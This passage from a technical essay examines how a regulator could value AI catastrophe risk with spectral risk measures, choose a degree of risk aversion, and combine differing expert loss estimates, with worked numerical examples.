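B gives the catastrophe a 1% chance, so B's figure is $1,000 billion × g(0.01). The variant of B also gives it a 1% chance but is unsure whether it would cost $100 billion (a 90% chance) or $9,100 billion (10%). There is then a 1% chance of losing the first $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing the other $9,000 billion, so the figure is $100 billion × g(0.01) + $9,000 billion × g(0.001).

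| Weighting | Weight on the worst 1% | B, certain of the damage ($ billion) | B, unsure of the damage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (expected loss) | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Wang transform, θ = 0.5 | 3.4% | 34 | 47 |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 9.5% | 95 | 99 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 10% | 100 | 295 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Exponential, k = 100 | 63% | 632 | 920 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

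The figures for the first B range from $10 billion to $1,000 billion, although B's beliefs are the same in every row. These parameters are illustrative, and a regulator would need a reason for choosing any of them.

Exponential weights with k = 10 and power weights with a = 0.5 give almost the same figure for the first B. For the second B, the power weights give a figure three times as large as the exponential weights do. The two weighting functions put nearly the same total weight on the worst 1% of cases but divide it differently within that 1%. A regulator therefore can't choose a family of weighting functions by checking that it gives a reasonable answer for one simple catastrophe.

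Expected shortfall gives the same figure for both experts at the 95% and 99% levels, because the whole catastrophe falls inside the tail, where expected shortfall takes a plain average. Yin and Zhu give a similar example of two risks whose largest losses are 500 and 1,100. Both have an expected loss of 50 and an expected shortfall of 300 at the 95% level and 350 at the 96% level. Wirch and Hardy proved that a measure is certain to rise when the same expected loss is spread over a wider range only if its distortion function g is strictly concave, meaning that it curves everywhere. The function for expected shortfall consists of two straight lines, so expected shortfall can stay the same. The functions for the other three families curve everywhere.

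### Every spectral measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls

Since φ never falls, one can build its graph from horizontal blocks, each starting at some level α and running to the right-hand edge at u = 1. A single block with a total weight of 1 is the weighting function for expected shortfall at level α. A stack of blocks is therefore a mixture of expected shortfalls, in which each one's share is the area of its block:

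ρ(X) = ∫ ES_α(X) dμ(α)

ES_α is expected shortfall at level α, and μ gives the shares, which add up to 1. For example, a regulator might take half of the expected loss and half of the expected shortfall at 99%. The weight is then 0.5 up to the 99% level and 50.5 above it. B's figure is half of $10 billion plus half of $1,000 billion, or $505 billion.

*Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) describes the possible components of the mixture as running from expected shortfall at 0%, which is the expected loss, to expected shortfall at 100%, which is the largest possible loss. Smooth weighting functions use a continuous range of them. Power weighting with a = 0.5 puts half of the mixture on the expected loss and spreads the other half over all levels, with only 5% of the total above the 99% level. The expected loss contributes $5 billion of B's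 $100 billion, the levels up to 99% contribute $45 billion, and those above 99% contribute $50 billion.

This construction also gives a short proof that spectral measures are coherent, because expected shortfall is coherent and an average of coherent measures is coherent too. Acerbi arrived at spectral measures this way.

### What else the regulator accepts

Besides coherence, every spectral measure has two properties that a regulator may or may not want.

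The figure depends only on the loss distribution, so a terrorist attack and an AI failure with the same probabilities and losses get the same figure, regardless of who suffers the damage. The figure is also the same if the loss would come in a year when the government was already paying for another disaster, unless the regulator includes that disaster in X.

If losses always rise and fall together (are *comonotonic*), the figure for the combined loss also equals the sum of their separate figures. Wang argues that an insurer has no reason to give a discount for covering two such losses, because they can't offset each other, and can't charge extra, because the customer could buy two separate policies.

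This is useful when several parties share one loss. Suppose insurers pay the first $100 billion of any AI catastrophe and the government pays the rest. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the figure for the B who is unsure of the damage splits exactly into $10 billion for the insurers and $285 billion for the government. The insurers' share is 10 times their expected loss, while the government's is about 32 times its expected loss because it pays only in the rarest cases.

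*Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) cites a theorem by Kusuoka that, under mild technical conditions, a coherent measure with both of these properties must be spectral. A regulator that wants a coherent measure that isn't spectral has to give up one of the properties. For instance, it could calculate the expected loss under each of the three experts' probabilities and use the largest, $500 billion. This rule is coherent, but it depends on three loss distributions instead of one.

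Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful requirement for catastrophes. A $10,000 billion loss might be more than ten times as bad as a $1,000 billion loss if it left the government unable to borrow. Spectral weights can't reflect this, because they depend on how an outcome ranks among the possibilities, not on its size in dollars. Yin and Zhu describe a wider class of "convex" measures that need not be positively homogeneous.

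### Why the weights belong on the total yearly loss

Carpenter and colleagues can add up the expected losses of their scenarios whether or not the catastrophes are connected. Other spectral risk measures generally can't be added this way. A regulator who applied the weights to each scenario and then added the results would be assuming that the losses from all the catastrophes rise and fall together.

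Take again the ten catastrophes that each have a 1% yearly chance and a loss of $1,000 billion.

| Measure ($ billion) | Ten separate figures added up | Total loss, if independent | Total loss, if one cause triggers all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 1,000 | 387 | 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 10,000 | 1,438 | 10,000 |

Adding the separate figures gives the right answer only if one cause triggers all the catastrophes. If the catastrophes are independent, the sum is too high by a factor of about 2.6 under power weighting and 7 under expected shortfall. A cautious regulator might accept an overestimate, but the sum would be the same whether the economy relied on one AI model or several, so the regulator couldn't use it to measure the benefit of relying on several.

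Weighting each scenario separately also makes the figure depend on how finely the agency divides its scenarios. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the figure for B's catastrophe is $100 billion. Suppose the agency splits it into ten versions that can't happen together, each with a 0.1% chance and the same loss. The figure for each version is about $32 billion, and the ten sum to $316 billion. With a thousand versions, the sum is about $3,160 billion, more than three times the largest possible loss, although the danger hasn't changed. The total yearly loss has the same distribution however the agency divides the scenarios, so its figure stays at $100 billion.

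The regulator should therefore apply the weights only to the simulated yearly totals. The regulator multiplies each sorted total by its weight and adds up the results, following Acerbi's version of the formula for simulated data. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the worst of a million simulated years gets 0.1% of the weight, a thousand times what it would get under equal weighting.

Acerbi proved that the result approaches the true figure as the number of simulated years grows, provided that the weights have a maximum and the expected loss is finite. Rarer losses require more simulated years. Dowd and Cotter, who calculate the integral directly, recommend about 10,000 slices of the probability scale for losses that follow a bell curve. In 10,000 simulated years, expert A's catastrophe would happen about ten times on average, but it could easily happen six or fourteen times by chance.

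## What a degree of aversion means and where its value could come from

Under the weightings compared so far, expert B's catastrophe figures range from $10 billion to $1,000 billion. To defend one of these weightings, a regulator has to know what its parameter means and then find a value for it.

If the distortion function g assigns 10% to a probability of 1%, the regulator considers a 1% chance of losing some amount of money as bad as losing a tenth of it for certain. The parameter sets this equivalence for every probability. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, a 10% chance of a loss is as bad as losing 32% of it for certain, and a 0.1% chance is as bad as losing 3.2% of it.

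### Rank against size

The exchange rate is the same for small and enormous losses because spectral weights depend on an outcome's rank, not its size.

Expected utility theory, the usual account of risk aversion in economics, leaves the probabilities unchanged and explains risk aversion by assuming that each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) says that expected utility magnifies the effects of bad outcomes, whereas a distortion function reflects a tendency to overstate their probability.

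The next table compares two regulators who both value B's catastrophe at $100 billion. One uses power weighting with a = 0.5. The other uses expected utility and treats the harm from a loss of L trillion dollars as proportional to e^(3.88L) − 1.

| 1% chance of losing ($ billion) | Expected loss | Power weighting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
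| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,800 |

Neither column is obviously right. The power-weighting regulator applies the same tenfold markup to a loss that a large state could borrow to cover and to one that might ruin it. The expected-utility regulator is almost risk-neutral about the smallest loss, but would accept a certain loss of $8,800 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing $10,000 billion. Other utility functions grow less steeply, but the difficulty is general. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which strongly suggests that the diminishing value of money can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. The paper also discusses whether one risk function can apply to all of a person's choices. It is reasonable to ask the same about a function that has to cover losses of both $100 billion and $10,000 billion.

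Spectral measures have their own theory of choice, Menahem Yaari's *dual theory* (1987). Expected utility rests on the *independence axiom*: someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a lottery between X and a third prospect Z to the same lottery between Y and Z. Yaari's axiom mixes payoffs instead of chances. Someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer half of X plus half of Z to half of Y plus half of Z, provided that the payoffs rise and fall together. The resulting theorem, summarized by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), is that anyone who satisfies this axiom and four more basic ones ranks prospects by applying one function to the probabilities and adding up the results, as in Wang's formula for insurance premiums.

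In *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, Wächter and Mazzoni (2010) ask what payment would make an insurer indifferent between accepting a loss and refusing it. If the insurer is risk-averse and follows the dual theory, the payment is a spectral risk measure. If the insurer follows expected utility, the payment generally isn't even a coherent risk measure.

A regulator can also combine the two kinds of aversion. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, show that for small risks the combined premium is roughly the sum of two terms, one for the curvature of the utility function and one for the curvature of g. Combining them would suit a government that cares about the size of a loss as well as its rank, but the result would no longer be a spectral risk measure.

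### When one regulator is more averse than another

Suppose two regulators have distortion functions g₁ and g₂. The second is more averse if g₂ is a concave transformation of g₁, meaning that g₂(s) = T(g₁(s)) for some T whose slope never increases. For example, power weighting with a = 0.25 is the square root of power weighting with a = 0.5. Eeckhoudt and Laeven prove that this condition holds exactly when the ratio −g″(s)/g′(s) is at least as large for the second regulator as for the first at every probability s. Wächter and Mazzoni interpret the ratio as the proportional rate at which weights grow towards worse outcomes. For expected shortfall, the ratio is zero inside the tail.

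Within each of the four families, a stronger parameter always makes the regulator more averse in this sense, but regulators from different families may not be comparable. For example, the ratio is 10 everywhere for exponential weights with k = 10, and 0.5/s for power weights with a = 0.5, so the power weights grow faster within the worst 5% of cases and more slowly everywhere else.

Comparing the ratio only in the tail can be misleading. To remove a 2% chance of losing $1,000 billion, the power-weighting regulator would pay $141 billion and the exponential regulator $181 billion, even though the power-weighting regulator has the larger ratio at 2% and at every smaller probability. Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, conclude that the ratio isn't a consistent measure of risk aversion as economists usually define it. They compare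 accumulated weights instead, which here means comparing g₁ and g₂ directly. A regulator whose g is higher at every probability will pay at least as much as the other for full protection against any loss.

However, full protection is rarely available. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, show that the ordinary definition of risk aversion corresponds to a willingness to buy full insurance, and a stronger definition to a willingness to buy partial insurance. Brandtner and Kürsten also test the families against the economist Stephen Ross's strict standard, which covers people whose wealth remains uncertain. Expected shortfall, exponential weights and power weights all fail to rank people consistently by this standard. Brandtner and Kürsten (2014) report in the earlier version of their paper, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk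 and spectral risk measures*, that willingness to pay for insurance may even fall as the risk parameter rises.

In an invented example, a regulator faces B's 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion and a 4% chance of losing $100 billion. The two losses never happen in the same year. A safety measure would remove only the risk of the $100 billion loss, saving $4 billion a year on average. The table shows the most the regulator would pay for this measure.

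| Family | Mild aversion | Stronger aversion | Extreme aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | $40 billion (90%) | $80 billion (95%) | $0 (99%) |
| Exponential | $30 billion (k = 10) | $36 billion (k = 100) | $5 billion (k = 300) |
| Power | $12 billion (a = 0.5) | $16 billion (a = 0.25) | $7 billion (a = 0.05) |

The weights always total 1, so putting more weight on the worst 1% of cases leaves less for the rest. A regulator who raises the parameter far enough disregards the smaller danger. This matters for AI because most safety measures remove only part of the danger. Brandtner and Kürsten found that the problem disappears if returns jointly follow a bell curve, but catastrophic losses are far from following one.

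Many economists expect people to avoid a risk more if they already face another one that they can't escape. Brandtner (2018), in *Expected Shortfall, spectral risk measures, and the aggravating effect of background risk*, shows that spectral measures can't represent this reaction because they are subadditive. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, B's catastrophe adds $100 billion to the government's risk figure if the government faces no other risk, but only $51 billion if it already faces an independent 1% chance of a $1,000 billion war.

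### Disputed results for power and exponential weights

Dowd and colleagues paired each standard utility function with a weighting function of similar shape and the same parameter. For power weights with a parameter between 0 and 1, the risk figure for bell-curve losses fell from 1.062 at 0.1 to 0.664 at 0.5 and 0.096 at 0.9. A higher parameter in the utility function means more aversion, so the figure oddly seemed to fall as the user became more averse. They also reported that the figure was zero when the parameter was zero, and concluded that users should be especially careful with power weights.

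Wächter and Mazzoni attribute the fall to a misunderstanding of the parameter, a. In the weighting function, a smaller a means more aversion and 1 means risk neutrality, so the figure should fall as a rises. They also doubt the rise from zero. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact figure is 1/(1 + a), which is 0.909 at a = 0.1, but Dowd and colleagues reported 0.514.

The numerical method probably caused the error. Dowd and colleagues divided the probability scale into 10,000 slices. At a = 0.1, the worst slice has 40% of the total weight, and leaving it out would reduce the exact answer to about 0.51. The same error in an estimate of AI losses would leave out the catastrophes that the regulator chose the weights to emphasize.

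Dowd and colleagues also objected that the figure approaches the expected loss at one end of the parameter's range, and so ignores how widely losses vary. But any measure with adjustable aversion should do that when the aversion reaches zero. They further objected that adding a fixed amount to every loss could reverse the effect of raising the parameter. Wächter and Mazzoni show that it can't, because the weights total 1 at every setting, so the figure always rises by exactly that amount. Brandtner (2016), in a comment on *Spectral Risk Measures*, likewise attributes the paper's findings to misinterpretations and wrong conclusions.

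One of the paper's warnings still holds after these corrections. A regulator can't take a coefficient of risk aversion from a study based on expected utility and use it as the parameter of a weighting function. The parameter k is a rate per dollar in exponential utility but a rate per unit of probability in exponential weights. Wächter and Mazzoni tested a published recipe for converting one into the other and found that it fails. When every outcome doubles, a spectral risk measure must also double, but the price given by exponential utility doesn't. Wächter and Mazzoni later proposed their own conversion, but Brandtner and Kürsten (2017), in *Consistent modeling of risk averse behavior with spectral risk measures*, found that it violates the axioms of the theories it was meant to link.

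### The independence objection

Many decision theorists consider it irrational to weight outcomes by rank, because doing so violates the independence axiom. Suppose a government can stop a risky AI deployment at a sure cost of $300 billion, or allow it and accept a 10% chance of losing $1,000 billion. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the weighted loss is $300 billion for stopping the deployment and $316 billion for allowing it, so the government stops it.

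Suppose there is also a 1% chance that some other disaster happens first and brings the total loss to $1,000 billion whatever the government decided. The figure for stopping rises to $370 billion, but the figure for allowing rises to only $330 billion, so the government should now allow the deployment. Independence would forbid this switch because the added disaster has the same probability and leads to the same total loss either way. In the original choice, the government could remove all uncertainty by accepting a $300 billion loss. It no longer can, so power weighting puts less value on stopping.

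The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that people make choices of this kind too. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses: call the choices irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility theory, or give up the theory, as Buchak does.

Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that three of a person's attitudes matter for a decision. Utilities reflect how much the person values each outcome, credences reflect how likely the person thinks it is, and an attitude to risk determines how much the worse possibilities count relative to the better ones. A spectral risk measure is the special case in which utility is proportional to money. Buchak's standard example is a person who squares the probability of doing better. This person values an even chance of 100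 or nothing at 25 instead of 50, and would put B's catastrophe at $19.9 billion.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that expected utility can account for all the same preferences if each outcome's value depends on the gamble it belongs to. Buchak agrees that this works formally but objects that the new values mix two attitudes and no longer correspond to anything recognizable. In one example, outcomes with ordinary utilities of 3 and 6 get new values of 5.1 and 2.4, so the better outcome ranks lower. Subtracting the same amount from all the ordinary utilities, which shouldn't matter, can change the order again.

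Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. For example, a person might be offered a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, or a certain 50. Valuing each bet at 25 gives a total squared error of 6,250 however the coin lands, while valuing each at 50 gives 5,000. Buchak answers that inaccurate estimates don't lead the person to choose an option that turns out worse in every case. Pettigrew's criticism has little force against a regulator who publishes the expected loss next to the spectral figure, because the regulator can use the expected loss of $10 billion as a forecast and the spectral figure of $100 billion to express how much the danger matters.

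Rachael Briggs raises a more practical difficulty, which Buchak acknowledges as a real drawback. A person who weights outcomes by rank can't give each part of a decision a stable value and then combine the values. The government in the example needed to know about the other disaster before it could decide about the deployment. In a related result, *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* proves that, among distortion measures, only the expected loss guarantees that adding the same independent loss to two options leaves their ranking unchanged.

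*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticizes both theories, partly because Buchak's violates *Betweenness*, the principle that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a random choice of the two. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $316 billion, but a coin toss between the two is as bad as a certain loss of $387 billion. The paper also argues that neither theory allows attitudes to risk to vary with the stakes, which may be the more serious fault for catastrophes.

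These arguments don't rule out spectral weights, but they are another reason for a regulator to apply the weights to all the relevant dangers together rather than let separate offices apply them to separate decisions.

### Capital standards

Financial regulators have already chosen probability levels for rare losses. The Basel rules for banks' trading losses use expected shortfall at 97.5%. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, uses value-at-risk at 99.5% over one year, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall at 99% over one year. The Basel Committee was still considering the move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall in 2012, according to *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013).

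| Standard, applied to yearly losses ($ billion) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, expected shortfall at 97.5% | 4 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Solvency II, value-at-risk at 99.5% | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Swiss Solvency Test, expected shortfall at 99% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These figures are amounts of capital, not prices. An insurer that holds $1,000 billion against B's catastrophe still has the money if nothing happens, and its yearly cost is only the return its investors require. If that return is 5%, the price under the Swiss standard would be the $10 billion expected loss plus 5% of the other $990 billion, or $59.5 billion. This rule is itself a spectral measure that puts 95% of the weight on the expected loss and 5% on expected shortfall. A regulator who used the $1,000 billion as an annual fee would charge about 17 times as much.

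The probability levels express a supervisor's judgment about how often a financial firm may fail. Customers may be less tolerant of failure. In *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*, 181 participants said how much they would pay for contracts from insurers with different risks of default, and the amounts fell sharply as the risk rose. But supervisors and customers are both judging the failure of one firm in a system that would survive it, which differs in kind from a loss that brought down most insurers at once or exhausted the finances of the government backing them. The standards also give little weight to losses far beyond their chosen level, and Solvency II requires no capital for A's catastrophe.

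### Prices of catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Its price shows how investors weight a rare loss. Suppose investors have a 1% chance each year of losing everything they put into a bond, and it pays 3.4% a year above the safe rate. They are then treating a 1% chance as if it were 3.4%. Under the Wang transform, this corresponds to θ = 0.5, and the figure for B's catastrophe is then $34 billion.

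Estimating aversion from bond prices has an advantage over using a questionnaire, because real money is at stake. But the estimate reflects the aversion of professional investors, for whom each bond is a small part of a portfolio. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on their other investments, so they accept a fairly low return. An AI catastrophe costing $1,000 billion might also cause a crash in share prices, and the same investors would then demand a much higher return. Dowd and colleagues cite a theoretical result by the actuary Hans Bühlmann that market prices behave locally as if investors had exponential utility, with an aversion that depends on their net wealth. If that is right, a parameter estimated from small losses would change once a loss was large enough to affect the whole market's wealth.

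The extra interest also reflects factors other than risk aversion, such as the difficulty of selling the bond quickly and doubts about the model that produced the 1%. Attributing all of it to risk aversion would make θ too high.

Ordinary insurance purchases have a different bias. Friedl, Lima de Miranda and Schmidt found in an experiment that people would pay significantly more to insure against a risk that affected them alone than one they shared with others. They explain this by social comparison, since a loss hurts less if the neighbours suffer it too. A government has reason to be more averse to shared losses, because when everyone suffers a loss together, nobody is left to provide help. Household insurance purchases are therefore a poor guide to how averse a government should be.

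### Criteria for industrial accidents

Some safety regulators explicitly set disproportionately strict limits on accidents that kill many people at once. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times rarer, whereas a risk-neutral rule would require them to be only 10 times rarer.

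For a single all-or-nothing accident, this trade-off matches power weighting with a = 0.5. The figure is then the loss times the square root of its probability, so it stays the same when the loss becomes ten times as large and 100 times rarer. This gives B a figure of $100 billion. In Britain, analysts have usually drawn the line so that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which corresponds to a = 1 and gives B a figure of $10 billion.

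The match is only partial. The guideline sets a limit that a site either stays within or exceeds, so it gives little guidance on how much to pay to reduce a risk. It also covers a range of accidents at each site. If a site were exactly at the limit for every number of deaths, its figure under power weighting with a = 0.5 would be infinite unless the death toll had an upper bound.

There is also an ethical objection to this kind of weighting. Suppose a planner can remove either a one-in-a-million chance of 100 deaths or a one-in-20,000 chance of 10 deaths. Power weighting with a = 0.5 favours removing the first, although the second causes five times as many deaths on average. Someone who thinks each life should count equally will reject that choice. A defender could answer that a large accident does further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. But then it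 would be better to estimate that damage and include it in the loss than to represent it by a weight.

Accident criteria reflect a public judgment about shared losses more closely than bond prices do. But the Dutch and British rules concern people living near a factory or chemical store, whom the rest of the country can still help, and neither rule was designed for a disaster that leaves nowhere unaffected.

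### Asking officials

A regulator could also ask the officials responsible for the decision what certain loss would be as bad as a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion. The answer, divided by $1,000 billion, gives g(0.01). If an official says $100 billion, the next question should keep the same loss but change the probability, for example to 0.1%. An answer of about $32 billion would fit power weights with a = 0.5, while about $10 billion would fit exponential weights with k = 10. A question about a 1% chance of losing $10,000 billion then tests whether any spectral measure fits, since every such measure would multiply the first answer by ten, to $1,000 billion. If the official would give up much more than that to avoid the risk, the size of the loss matters to the official as well as its rank.

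Such answers may not predict what people actually choose. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and fitted 17 standard models to them, including expected utility and models that reweight probabilities. All the models poorly predicted the 12 insurance choices that each person also made, often doing worse than random guesses. An official has even less practice at trading a certain $100 billion against a remote catastrophe, so the answers will probably depend on how the regulator words the questions.

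An official could also give quite different values depending on whether they answer with their own reputation, their department's budget or the public interest in mind. Even an official who tries to speak for the public can't know how averse each member of it is. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) considers how to choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, and concludes that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences but still put some on the better ones. This argument would apply to AI catastrophes too, where the people at risk include almost everyone. It supports a weighting function that rises with the loss, though it doesn't determine how steeply, and it counts against expected shortfall, which ignores every outcome outside the tail.

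Direct questioning is still the only one of these methods that can address the decision the government faces. Bond prices and accident rules are more useful as checks on the answers. For instance, an official whose answers imply a figure far below $34 billion for B's catastrophe would be less averse than the bond investors in the example, even though those investors can spread their losses more easily than a government can.

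### Safety margins that count twice

Any of these values will be too high if the experts have already allowed for risk aversion in their estimates. Suppose B believes the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance but reports 1% to be safe. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the figure rises from $71 billion to $100 billion, and the regulator can't tell that B's caution caused the increase.

The error is larger when the estimate comes from a price. An insurer that uses power weighting with a = 0.5 would treat B's 1% chance as 10% and charge $100 billion. If the regulator mistakes the 10% for the insurer's real estimate and applies the same weighting again, the figure becomes $316 billion. Applying a = 0.5 twice is the same as applying a = 0.25 once, so the regulator uses a degree of aversion that neither it nor the insurer chose. With the Wang transform, applying the weighting twice adds the two values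 of θ.

The scenario method of Carpenter and colleagues can have this problem because it relies on underwriters, who normally quote prices that include a margin for uncertainty, capital and profit. The regulator should ask them for probabilities and losses that they consider as likely to be too high as too low. It can check the answers by asking what premium would let them just break even over a very large number of similar contracts, with no profit and no cost of capital. If that premium is well above the expected loss implied by their estimates, they may have misunderstood a question or left a margin in the premium. If the two agree, both could still include a margin, so the regulator should also ask each underwriter what allowance they made for caution, and remove it before applying the weights.

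## Applying the weights across outcomes or across experts

A regulator that has chosen a weighting function still has three loss distributions, one from each expert, and needs one figure. It can combine them in three ways:

- *Pooling first*: average the experts' probabilities to form one loss distribution, the *linear pool*, and apply the weighting function to its quantiles.
- *Weighting first*: apply the weighting function to each expert's distribution, then average the figures.
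- *Ranking the experts*: work out one figure per expert, sort the figures, and take an average that gives the higher ones more weight.

The order of pooling and weighting can matter as much as the weighting function. In the three-expert example, expected shortfall at 99% is $10,000 billion when pooling comes first and $3,670 billion when weighting comes first.

### Why pooling first never gives the lower figure

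If the regulator trusts the experts equally, the linear pool gives a 1.67% chance of a $10,000 billion loss (a third of C's 5%), a 0.33% chance of a $1,000 billion loss and a 0.03% chance of a $100 billion loss. The chance of any catastrophe is 2.03%. These are the probabilities for someone who picks an expert at random and then believes that expert completely.

| Weighting ($ billion) | A | B | C | Weighting first | Pooling first |
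|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (expected loss) | 0.1 | 10 | 500 | 170 | 170 |
| φ(u) = 2u | 0.2 | 20 | 975 | 332 | 337 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 2,236 | 780 | 1,303 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 2 | 200 | 10,000 | 3,401 | 3,401 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,670 | 10,000 |

The proof takes a few lines. Let wᵢ be the regulator's trust in expert i, with the wᵢ adding up to 1, and let Sᵢ(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a loss above x. In terms of the distortion function g,

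pooling first = ∫₀^∞ g(Σ wᵢSᵢ(x)) dx

weighting first = Σ wᵢ ∫₀^∞ g(Sᵢ(x)) dx = ∫₀^∞ Σ wᵢ g(Sᵢ(x)) dx

Because g is concave, its value at an average of probabilities is at least the average of its values at those probabilities. So g(Σ wᵢSᵢ(x)) ≥ Σ wᵢ g(Sᵢ(x)) at every x, and integrating both sides preserves the inequality. With no aversion, g(s) = s and the two sides are equal.

Most of the gap under power weighting comes from losses between $1,000 billion and $10,000 billion, which only C thinks possible. Pooling first raises the pooled probability of such a loss from 1.67% to 12.9%. Weighting first raises C's probability from 5% to 22.4%, and averaging that with the other two experts' zeros gives 7.5%. Pooling first gives the higher result because it divides C's probability by three before weighting, and power weighting raises smaller probabilities by a larger percentage.

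The order also makes no difference if g is a straight line over the range of the experts' probabilities. For expected shortfall at 95%, g is a straight line up to a probability of 5%. No expert's probability is higher than that, so both orders give $3,401 billion. At 99% they differ by $6,330 billion, so a regulator that compared them only at 95% would wrongly conclude that the order didn't matter.

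The gap has a limit. With three equally trusted experts, pooling first can give at most three times the other figure, because the pooled probability never exceeds the highest of the three estimates. With a hundred equally trusted experts, the limit is a hundred times.

### What weighting first does to the distributions

Averaging the experts' figures may seem to avoid merging their distributions. In fact it merges them by *quantile averaging*, which averages the experts' losses at each probability level. If qᵢ(u) is expert i's quantile, then

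Σ wᵢ ∫₀¹ φ(u) qᵢ(u) du = ∫₀¹ φ(u) [Σ wᵢqᵢ(u)] du

and the right-hand side is the spectral measure of the averaged quantiles. The resulting distribution looks very different from the linear pool.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 97.97% | 95% |
| Possible losses | 0.03% chance of $100 billion, 0.33% of $1,000 billion, 1.67% of $10,000 billion | 4% chance of $3,333 billion, 0.9% of $3,667 billion, 0.1% of $3,700 billion |
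| Expected loss | $170 billion | $170 billion |
| Standard deviation | $1,281 billion | $742 billion |

Quantile averaging keeps C's frequency, because the average loss at a given quantile is above zero if any expert's loss is. It cuts the severity from C's $10,000 billion to about $3,500 billion, a loss that none of the experts expects, and leaves no probability of a $10,000 billion loss.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging gives the lower variance. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains that this can be a problem because the range of a quantile average is only as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, however far apart the experts are. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a loss would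 be between $10 billion and $20 billion, and another is 90% sure that it would be between $1,010 billion and $1,020 billion. The quantile average then gives a 90% chance of a loss between $510 billion and $520 billion, which both experts consider very unlikely.

Another weakness of the linear pool is that one pessimist can determine the whole tail. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* gives an invented example in which two experts estimate the chance that a dike fails in severe conditions. The 95% quantile is 10% for one expert and 90% for the other. Even if the pessimist gets a tenth of the trust, the pool's 95% quantile is 86%. Averaging the quantiles with the same split of trust would give 18%.

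The pooled expected shortfall is the same whenever expert C gets at least 20% of the trust, because C's catastrophe then fills the worst 1% of cases. If a regulator found a flaw in C's reasoning and cut C's share from a third to 20%, pooling first would still give $10,000 billion, while weighting first would give $2,404 billion instead of $3,670 billion.

Calculating both figures shows how much the experts' disagreement adds. Under power weighting, the pooled $1,303 billion includes the expected loss of $170 billion and about $610 billion for the risk within the experts' own distributions. The other $524 billion or so is there only because the three experts disagree. Whether a regulator should include this amount depends partly on whether the pool is a legitimate probability distribution.

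To simulate the linear pool, the regulator can pick an expert at random for each simulated year and draw all of that year's losses from that expert's distribution. It should not average the experts' probabilities for each scenario and then simulate the scenarios independently, because an expert who is pessimistic about one catastrophe is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose each of ten independent catastrophes would cost $1,000 billion. One expert gives each a 10% yearly chance, and another thinks none can happen. If the regulator gives each catastrophe a 5% chance, the expected shortfall at 99% is about $3,110 billion. If it instead picks one of the two experts at random for each year, the expected shortfall is about $3,730 billion, although the expected loss is $500 billion either way.

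### Options between the two

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, propose *angular averaging*, a compromise between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a graph of cumulative probability against loss, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, quantile averaging averages them horizontally, and angular averaging averages them along sloping lines. The user chooses an angle from 0° (horizontal) to 90° (vertical), ideally the one that would have worked best for past forecasts.

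A spectral figure based on an angular average always lies between the figures from weighting first and pooling first. Taylor and Meng show that angular averaging is equivalent to adding the same steadily rising amount to every expert's quantiles, pooling the results, and then subtracting that amount. The inequality above then gives the lower limit, and subadditivity gives the upper one. So a regulator without past forecasts to fit the angle still knows the range. In the three-expert example with power weighting, the range is $780 billion to $1,303 billion.

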